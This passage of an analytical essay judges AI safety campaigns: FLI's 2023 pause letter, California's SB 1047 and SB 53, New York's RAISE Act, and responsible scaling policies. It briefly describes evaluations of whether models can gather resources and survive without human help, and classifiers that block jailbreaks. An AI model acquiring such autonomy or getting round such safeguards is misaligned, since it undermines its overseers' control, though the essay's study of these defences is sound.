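|---|---|---|
| Without ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 5% | 10% |
| With ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 60% | 80% |

On these figures, the letter adds 5 points without OpenAI's products and 20 with them. The products add 55 points without the letter and 70 with it. Crediting each cause with what it adds when the other is present gives 90 points, but the total rise is only 75, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide those 75 points. For a retrospective on the letter, the relevant figure is 20, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already out when FLI published it. The letter's contribution is less than 20 points if somebody else would have raised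 the alarm soon afterwards.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Anything officials did from June onwards could be a response to this statement instead of FLI's letter, or to both.

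The wording of later events helps to separate the effects of the March letter from those of the May statement. FLI wrote about losing control of civilisation and machines that might replace humans, but it did not use the word "extinction" in the body of its letter. So when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, referred to extinction risk in a speech that September, the May statement was the more likely source. Pollsters asked about a six-month pause, and effective altruists later held a debate on pausing AI, because FLI's March letter had made that proposal famous.

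Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator who opposed the letter, complained in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that the "ill-advised proposal" had received far more attention than it deserved. His complaint confirms that the letter got a lot of attention because, unlike FLI, he had no reason to exaggerate its fame.

The evidence that the letter changed what governments did is much weaker. The European Union was already drafting its AI law. FLI also reported that a policy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases in the week of the letter, but such a complaint probably takes more than a few days to prepare. The best example is UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, which according to FLI used the letter to urge its members to act faster on its AI ethics principles. This at least links the letter directly to an official body, but UNESCO was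 promoting principles it already had, and FLI did not name a country that moved faster as a result.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a progression from the alarm of 2023 to the government safety institutes of later years, and takes this as a sign that fear of losing control drives state policy. The order of events fits that account, but it would be the same if governments had been reacting to AI products. The paper acknowledges that greater concern doesn't necessarily change policy.

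Tegmark's more modest claim, that the letter made it easier to express fear, is better supported, both by the signatories' interviews and by Axios, which had no stake in the campaign. Tegmark told Albergotti that there had been "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" before the letter. If so, FLI gave people an occasion to voice fears they already had. That probably started the debate earlier, but given ChatGPT's popularity and the May statement, there would very likely have been a debate without FLI.

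### Rivals, opponents and a changed verdict

Critics of the letter often bring up Elon Musk. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that the early signatories included Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Mostaque and Leahy were already running AI companies, and Musk later built xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. A ban on models better than the leader's current one can benefit companies that are behind by giving them time to catch up. FLI had argued that six months was too short to catch up, but it was referring to other countries.

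Musk's company may have damaged the letter's credibility, because anyone who disliked the demand could now dismiss it as a rival's tactic. The company isn't itself a harm done by the letter, since signing it can hardly have caused him to compete with OpenAI, whose leaders he had already fallen out with. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost the respect of AI developers, whose cooperation they would need. He was a competitor too, so he had his own reasons for disliking a pause.

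Ng's article is better evidence of a backlash because he named the cause, calling the proposal a "wake-up call" and urging optimists to answer the "doomsayers". He and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, also argued against the pause in an online conversation. Both might well have fought AI regulation later anyway, but the letter gave them an early reason to organise.

FLI also drew criticism from AI ethics researchers, who study harms from existing systems, such as bias. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), virtually all the critics of the 2023 open letters thought the letters neglected such harms. FLI replied in its FAQ that the two kinds of concern were compatible, and listed discrimination and misinformation among the harms it wanted to reduce. These researchers might have been useful allies, since they also wanted governments to regulate AI companies.

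Mowshowitz is the clearest case of an evaluator who changed his mind. He considered the letter deeply flawed and declined to sign it, but at the time he was happy that it existed. In October 2025, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he wrote: "This was a mistake. I was wrong." He thought the letter had weakened the impact of the May statement, which he considered much better. He also said that for years opponents had used the letter "as a club" against anyone who warned about advanced AI, by assuming they must have wanted the pause.

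Mowshowitz's second reason is stronger than his first, because Marcus, who disagrees with him about a great deal else, had reported the same kind of treatment within six months of signing. Mowshowitz gives no evidence for the first reason. FLI's letter did not put off the heads of three leading AI companies, who signed the May statement two months later. In the forum thread *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a person who had signed both thought the pause letter had "genuinely helped the discourse" and called the new statement a valuable supplement. Neither that commenter nor Mowshowitz can know how people would have received the May statement without the letter.

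### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

About six months after the letter, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Nearly all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but Alexander reported that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause FLI had proposed. He called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for some other position.

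One objection was that a pause would create an overhang, meaning AI would improve suddenly when the pause ended, and researchers would find that harder to manage than steady progress. Another was that the companies most likely to obey were the ones that cared most about safety, and they would lose ground to the rest. Some participants therefore wanted to save a pause for the moment just before AI became dangerous. Others wanted a pause to last until governments had set up a regulator, and still others wanted a complete stop.

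Matthew Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, but he thought an indefinite one would probably be net negative. He also thought effective altruists could make an indefinite pause more likely by campaigning for a pause in general terms. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years.

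Barnett's argument starts with earlier moratoriums. Scientists quickly lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963 and never ended. In 2011 Germany suspended nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. Barnett thought an AI pause would also become lasting because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, so regulators who demanded proof would never be satisfied. Overhang would make them even more reluctant to end the pause, since the jump in AI capabilities when it ended would grow with every year of delay.

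Barnett concluded that such a ban would eventually collapse unless something like a global police state enforced it. He reasoned that training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, so more people would become able to break the ban, and any country that broke it could become enormously rich. He accepted that a police state would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe, but did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough. He also counted the delay to medicine and prosperity as a harm.

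Alexander thought world dictatorship was an unlikely result, because global treaties usually fail when countries refuse to sign or don't comply. David Manheim, who favoured regulation, came away thinking a long delay was more plausible than he had believed. But he doubted that a policy would stay in place after everyone agreed it was pointless.

To count this as a harm of FLI's letter, an evaluator must estimate how much the letter raised the chance of an indefinite ban. So far the effect looks small, because no government has imposed even a short pause. Barnett's prediction that campaigners would ask for more as AI improved has been more accurate. In October 2025, FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would have no fixed end date and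 would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, over four times as many as signed the letter.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, raised an objection much like Barnett's. He didn't see how research could continue under a rule that banned a technology until it was proven safe, and he feared that enforcing the rule would require a global body with unchecked power. Tegmark answered that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz agreed that people can oppose something publicly before they have a detailed plan. He signed this statement, partly because it left ordinary AI development alone.

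### The demands of 2026

In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety described the 2025 statement as building on both letters of 2023. The link to FLI's letter is easy to accept, since FLI also organised the statement. It is much harder to show that the letter influenced the AI companies when they began to talk about slowing down.

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI. *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) called this an "echo" of FLI's 2023 letter, and admitted that the letter "was not heeded". Critics also linked the proposal to the letter. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) pointed out that three years after the letter, AI had spread and humans were still around. That is weak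 evidence against FLI, which had given no date for a catastrophe. The project's stronger argument was that states would not trust one another enough to stop, and that no one could force a powerful state to comply. Anthropic had accepted that a pause needs global coordination, but so far it was offering only research into how to achieve it.

Anthropic's stated reason was that AI systems might soon improve themselves without much human help, which was not FLI's main argument in 2023. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. A company could have reached these reasons by watching its own models. Musk, by then the head of a rival laboratory, agreed with Amodei, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

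The vocabulary is also evidence against direct influence. In July, employees of the leading laboratories had published a letter asking for the tools to "pace" AI development, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised them for distancing themselves from the word "pause". Ball, who had joined OpenAI, also signed. Amodei went further and rejected the older demand outright. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as still calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though Lifland himself wants one as soon as possible.

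## A defeat judged again after later laws: California's SB 1047

FLI's letter asked AI companies to hold back voluntarily. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required them to take precautions, and in September the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker bill by the same senator. The defeat may have helped the later bill become law. Evaluators can check this claim better than most, because legislatures leave behind more documents than company boards do.

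### What the bill required

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill required developers, before training such a model, to secure it against theft, make sure they could shut it down promptly, and publish a safety plan, which they then had to follow. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a weapon such as a manufactured virus, or a disaster on the scale of $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from an AI acting with little supervision.

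From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check their customers, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

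If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest model covered, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. For most other violations, the main remedy was a court order. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous" because they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

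The Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action sponsored the bill. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, and so did Anthropic once legislators had adopted many of its amendments. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives. The state Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, and the state Senate passed it 29 to 9.

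### Three early post-mortems

Soon after the veto, Scott Alexander published the supporters' side on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous people who had worked for the bill. He dismissed Newsom's stated reason, that the bill covered only the largest models, because he knew of nobody who opposed it on those grounds. He suspected that Newsom had listened to donors such as the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall vote in 2021. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and Alexander admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway cared so much. The opponents had spent decades building political influence, and the safety movement was barely that old. Alexander concluded that the movement should consider allies on the left, whose magazines had covered the bill with surprising sympathy.

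His evidence about public opinion was stronger. Supporters and opponents had agreed on neutral wording for a poll, which found that Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25. He also used the stock market to test the claim that the bill would cripple the AI industry. After the veto, shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of whatever damage investors expected. The result is good evidence against a disaster, but the test would miss a moderate cost. If investors had expected the law to take 1 percent off these companies' value, the veto would have added only a third of a percent, which is hard to distinguish from normal daily price changes.

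Michaël Trazzi spent months making a documentary about the bill and listed what he learned in *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary* (Trazzi, 2025). He traced the arguments against the bill from letter to letter. They appeared to begin with Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying, and then the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, members of Congress and finally Pelosi repeated them. Andreessen Horowitz was a lead investor in Li's start-up. One of these arguments was that the bill would require "kill switches" on models that anyone can download. This was false from the start, and later amendments made that clearer. But Trazzi also met many start-up founders who were sincerely worried about such models, and he accepted that the bill would have discouraged Meta from releasing them by adding liability. Repetition is weak evidence of coordination, since people who share a worry will also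 use the same arguments.

The third post-mortem, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), came from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, nine days after the veto. Kohler and Klaus put part of the blame on the drafting. The first version of the bill included penalties for perjury and unfamiliar legal language, which alarmed developers of open models and made the bill a "lightning rod". Legislators had removed most of these provisions by August, but the two sides had already formed. Kohler and Klaus wanted future bills to keep the "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks but must show their work. They also recommended outside audits and reminded both sides that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care.

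The next bill had both a narrower text and a prepared governor, so its success can't show whether it needed more powerful allies, as Alexander's diagnosis suggests, or a better text, as Kohler and Klaus's suggests.

### From the veto to the working group

Alexander predicted that the supporters would get "the actual policy victory" the next year or soon after. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. To credit SB 1047 for SB 53, an evaluator has to trace the process from one bill to the other, as with Karnofsky's influence at OpenAI.

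The first link between SB 1047's defeat and the later laws is the governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). In it, he wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill ignored how and where people used a model and was not based on empirical study of AI's progress. He promised to work with experts and the legislature on a way forward, "including legislation and regulation".

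He announced a group of experts the same day. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, later described the group as part of the veto, in a statement printed in the Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) and the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) both start their account with the report Newsom commissioned "last fall", and neither mentions SB 1047. Wiener had a reason to credit his old bill and Newsom had a reason not to, but the timing supports Wiener. Newsom had ordered some studies of AI risk in 2023, so he might have asked for another report eventually, but it is hard to believe that he would have announced this one that day without a bill to veto.

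Alexander had ridiculed the new committee, comparing it to O. J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer. Li, an opponent of SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. Alexander was right about when the victory would come but wrong about how, because the law came through the committee he had expected nothing from.

### From the working group to SB 53

The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and issued the final text, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June (Inside Global Tech, 2025). Its guiding principle was "trust but verify". The group recommended openness about risks, reporting of harmful incidents, and thresholds that regulators could adapt, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). It also assessed SB 1047's proposals, according to a news summary,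 *California Reframes AI Regulations*.

One of the post-mortems may also have influenced the report directly. The phrase "trust but verify" is too common to prove this, but the report lists an "I. Klaus" as an author, probably the Ian Klaus who had urged legislators to keep that approach. One of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was president of the Carnegie Endowment.

The evidence for the next step, from the report and SB 1047 to SB 53, is the strongest in the chain. In July 2025, Assembly staff wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047", from the European Union's AI Act and from the working group's report. In process tracing, that statement is close to a "smoking gun". The two bills had the same author and the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Encode Justice and the economic security group sponsored both. SB 53's official subject line was still "CalCompute: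 foundation models: whistleblowers", and SB 1047 had also included CalCompute and whistleblower protections.

SB 53 lost the bills' flexible definition of whom to cover. In July, it still let the attorney general adjust that definition, but by September legislators had replaced this power with a yearly report of recommendations. The committee had also added annual outside audits from 2030 and a shutdown provision that only required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the audits among the provisions that legislators removed "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million.

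| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; publish summaries of the risk assessments |
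| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices |

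SB 53 also defines an incident much more narrowly. Under SB 1047, the theft of a model would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whereas under SB 53 it counts only if somebody is injured or killed as a result. The state may therefore never hear about the near misses that regulators in other industries learn from.

But SB 53 is stronger in some respects. Its penalty can apply to a company that fails to publish required information, even if nobody has been harmed, while SB 1047 would have reserved its large fines for harm or imminent danger. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, a separate reporting duty that SB 1047 didn't include.

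The comparison also casts doubt on one of Newsom's reasons for the veto. He had warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", yet SB 53 is also aimed at the largest models and puts its main duties on fewer companies. Either he changed his mind about this objection or it was never decisive. His other objection, the lack of expert study, no longer applied once the report came out. A law that mostly requires disclosure was also much easier for him to sign than one that forbids releases.

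### New York, Illinois and a second California bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is more directly connected to SB 1047. Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote it with Senator Andrew Gounardes, told Government Technology, "We focused a lot on what the feedback was for 1047." His proposal kept SB 1047's safety plans and outside audits but not its new board. City & State (2025), a magazine about New York politics, said SB 1047 inspired the bill. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so Bores and Gounardes can't have copied the finished California law.

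The version of New York's bill that passed in June would have banned the release of models that posed a catastrophic risk (Tech Brew, *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in (City & State, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). In her approval message, she objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). The signed version dropped the ban on dangerous releases and cut the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

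New York's final law is still somewhat stronger than California's. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), companies must report incidents within 72 hours, the deadline SB 1047 had set, and the state will create an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Bores had avoided proposing such an office after the complaints about SB 1047.

New York's RAISE Act complicates the story that SB 1047's defeat led to later victories. When SB 53 became law in California, Bores and Gounardes cited it as proof that safeguards were possible. Less than three months later, Hochul used it as a reason to weaken their bill. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies, called the alignment with California a positive step, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) praised New York for harmonising its rules instead of adding to a patchwork. SB 53 gave Hochul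 a moderate text to sign, which may have saved the RAISE Act from a veto, but it also made anything stronger look excessive.

Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 followed in 2026, and SB 1047 deserves much less credit for them. By then, anyone drafting such a bill could copy from two existing laws, so a duty to publish a safety plan or report incidents is no evidence of SB 1047's influence. A duty to keep a shutdown switch, or a ban on dangerous releases, would be better evidence, because SB 53 has neither. Even outside audits could have come from Kohler and Klaus or from the July version of SB 53. Crediting SB 1047 would require a sponsor who named it as a model, as Bores did in New York.

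### What the campaign cost

The veto of SB 1047 and the campaign for the bill are separate events, and the chain of events supports different verdicts on them. Compared with a signature, the veto caused a year's delay and the loss of audits, the release ban and the large fines. The successor laws can reduce that loss, but the veto still did net harm unless SB 1047 would have caused some harm that they avoid. The campaign looks much better when compared with what would have happened if Wiener had never introduced the bill, since it led to the working group and provided parts of two laws. That comparison also has to include the opposition the campaign provoked.

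Andreessen Horowitz had fought the bill loudly in 2024. In August 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with commitments of more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. That November the committee named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that favours AI safeguards.

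The choice of Bores as a target links the spending to the RAISE Act, and through it to SB 1047, but such a committee might have formed without the California fight. Andreessen Horowitz had already helped finance a similar committee for the cryptocurrency industry in the 2024 elections, so it had the method and the money. AI companies had also become far richer, and other states were proposing rules. SB 1047 probably made the industry organise earlier and made sponsors of safety bills more obvious targets, but its effect on the total amount spent is unknown.

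The attempt to override state laws could do much more damage. In June 2025, the law firm Fisher Phillips noted that Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House had passed as part of a budget bill. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators of both parties preferred to let states regulate, or at least would not defend this ban in public.

After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to override those laws and directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later. Congress has yet to enact a ban. Newsom had prepared for a federal law. SB 53 lets the state accept some federal rules on incident reports in place of its own, and his signing message asked legislators to align the law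 with any national standard that was at least as protective.

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 had already used the argument behind this push. According to Kohler and Klaus, they warned of overlapping state rules and said that national security was a federal matter. But the ban would also have covered state laws on discrimination, child safety and much else. Companies had reasons to want it that were unrelated to catastrophic risk, and it would probably have been proposed even without SB 1047.

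How much this matters depends on how far the campaign raised the chance of a federal override, which nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law like SB 53 lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points, and that the campaign raised the chance of having such a law by the end of 2025 from 30 to 80 percent, for a gain of 0.05 points. Suppose also that a federal override would destroy state protections, including future ones, worth 0.30 points. The campaign was then net negative if it raised the chance of an override by more than about 17 percentage points (0.05 divided by 0.30). That seems a lot to attribute to one vetoed bill, given the other reasons for the push. A reader who thinks SB 53 does almost nothing would judge the campaign net negative with a much smaller rise.

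### Would a milder bill have done better?

Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, suggested after the veto that its supporters break it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and thought that serious effort on any one of these would produce something sensible. He also warned the safety movement that a broad alliance with unions and other critics of technology would make the movement one more left-wing cause. Kohler and Klaus's complaint about the early drafting supports similar caution, because later concessions come too late if a bill's first version has already made enemies.

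Alexander replied that SB 1047 already was the compromise. Legislators had weakened it repeatedly, and its opponents had ignored the changes, misdescribed the text and kept predicting ruin. He wanted Ball to show that some group that had opposed this bill would accept a slightly weaker one.

The record of amendments supports Alexander's first point. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* lists the August 2024 changes. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety, dropped a planned regulatory division and the penalty of perjury, and allowed fines only for harm or an imminent threat. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

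SB 53 is a partial test of Ball's proposal, because it consists largely of two of his pieces, transparency and whistleblower protection. It passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0, Anthropic supported it, and the governor signed it. Some opponents became less hostile. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet wanted to amend the bill instead of defeating it, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it after all the cuts. So some opponents would accept a weaker bill, but only after much more than a slight weakening.

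Nobody can know how SB 53 would have fared in 2024. It might have passed, giving California a transparency law a year earlier and with less conflict. But in 2025 it came with a report from the governor's own experts, and legislators and companies could compare it with SB 1047 and find it moderate. Without SB 1047 before it, opponents might have attacked SB 53 as the extreme proposal and weakened it too. The changes made to the bill between July and September 2025 show that opponents were willing to try to weaken it.

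After the veto, some supporters of SB 1047 warned that the industry had rejected the best offer it would ever get, and that the next bill would be much harsher. Mowshowitz had written a month earlier that SB 1047 was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". The warning proved mistaken, as California's next bill was lighter and New York's became lighter while it awaited the governor's signature. Unions and civil society groups did join the coalition for SB 53, as Alexander had hoped and Ball had feared, but the bill stayed narrow.

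## A success judged again: companies' responsible scaling policies

The safety plan at the centre of SB 1047 and SB 53 began as something companies wrote for themselves. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, published the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic adopted the first one that month. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. This looked like a success, but on 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. People who had designed, defended or attacked the idea in 2023 then reassessed what it had achieved.

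### A threshold, a safeguard and a halt

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sets out the basic design. The developer chooses a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model too dangerous for the developer's current safeguards. It decides which safeguards such a model would require, and tests its models often enough to catch early signs of the ability. If a model reaches the threshold before those safeguards are ready, the developer stops work on more capable models until they are.

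One of METR's examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users, including its own staff, from getting that help, and stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A developer that couldn't prevent misuse could not use the model even internally, and one that couldn't prevent theft would have to avoid developing more such models.

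Anthropic grouped its thresholds and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under its first policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could gather resources and survive without human help. Testers counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, so that they would notice an ability while it was still unreliable.

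If one careful company halted, careless ones could take the lead, so METR suggested an escape clause. A company could continue if it thought its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

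Anthropic's version of the clause became broader over time, according to Williams and Freund:

| Policy | When Anthropic could do without the planned safeguards |
|---|---|
| First version, 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Second version | If a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards; Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate |
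| Version 3.0, 2026 | By default: the stronger safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will adopt if others do or if it has a clear lead |

### What people expected in 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who disclosed that he had helped draft the company's policy, argued for such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign for companies and governments to adopt that condition as a rule. He thought they would accept this more readily than an immediate pause, because they would be giving up possible future gains instead of present ones.

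In another forum discussion, Hubinger told a sceptic that Anthropic's conditions for pausing were "very clear". He thought there was a reasonable chance that its security rules would force it to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the rules were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so they would never stop it from doing anything it wanted to. Habryka then set up a prediction market on the question. Mowshowitz reported that by April 2026 the market's estimate of the chance of a pause was about zero.

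Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the design, went further and wrote that a very good policy, effectively implemented, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in the risk from AI. A commenter found this wild, and Christiano explained that he was imagining international regulation, which voluntary policies could not replace. The commenter became somewhat more optimistic but still guessed that the risk would fall only by a factor of about 1.25.

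A tenfold cut means removing 90 percent of the risk. Suppose the policies remove all of it if tests reveal the danger in time, every important developer has a good policy, and they all obey their policies even when that hurts their business. Otherwise the policies remove none. Christiano's figure more or less assumes adoption and obedience, so it needs a 90 percent chance that the tests give enough warning. With invented chances of 90 percent for the tests, 30 percent for adoption and 50 percent for obedience, the policies would remove 13.5 percent of the risk, cutting it by a factor of about 1.16 instead of 10.

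Governments did not adopt the regulation Christiano had in mind, so later events can't show that his estimate was wrong. But anyone deciding in 2023 whether to spend years on these policies also needed to know how likely good implementation was, which Christiano said was his main worry.

That autumn, a writer who had spent ten months working on AI standards reached the opposite verdict and predicted that the framework would be harmful by default. Other dangerous industries define an acceptable level of risk. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage frequency of once in 10,000 years. Anthropic gave no such number, so outsiders could not tell whether its thresholds were right. The writer also argued that an escape clause destroys the commitment, since every AI company thinks it is more responsible than its rivals.

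The writer's argument about the clause has held up well. Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers might take the lead.

The same critic's estimate of the danger is much harder to check. Some of the forecasters and researchers the critic asked put the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction above 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. Even if the chance were 5 percent a year, humanity would have had a 93 percent chance of surviving the 17 months to October 2026, so the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence about who was right.

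### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky had worked with METR on the idea in 2023. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, with the policy as his main job, and led the work on version 3.0. In a personal review published the same day as the new policy, he wrote that the policies had always had three goals. The first was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, since missing a public target would embarrass them. The second was to have companies try out practices that governments could later require, and the third was to build agreement about which AI abilities are dangerous.

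Karnofsky's best evidence for the effect on urgency is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons much better than they would have without something very like the policy. Researchers worked on classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, largely because the policy required robustness. Staff in many departments then had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and persuade partner companies to use them. Karnofsky thinks the public goal kept this work from failing for lack of priority.

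This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and he gives a plausible mechanism for it. But he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The protection covers a narrow set of uses, and Anthropic could have worked on weaker protection for a wider set.

Karnofsky says the policy had mixed results for security. It led Anthropic to hire and build more capacity, which he considers good. It also pushed staff towards protecting model weights, for example by limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems. He worries that they neglected many duller improvements that would have guarded against a wide range of attacks. Some staff thought the goal was to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it was much more modest. A company that met the standard on one reading could therefore fall far short on another.

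The evidence that these policies influenced regulation is stronger than Karnofsky suggests. He says laws now tend to require companies to have such a policy, but he has not seen regulation come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. A commenter noted that under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, companies should go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. California and New York also require companies to follow their own safety plans. However, a company that can rewrite its plan can partly choose what the law requires of it. Anthropic has published a separate compliance document, so version 3.0 of its policy did not automatically change its legal duties.

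### The line that nobody could see

METR's escape clause relied on there being a recognisable moment when AI became too dangerous, at which companies could sound the alarm. Karnofsky now says it was a mistake to imagine a single line like this. More than nine months after Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite paying for a large randomised trial. It could not show that its models were safe either. Karnofsky expects this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

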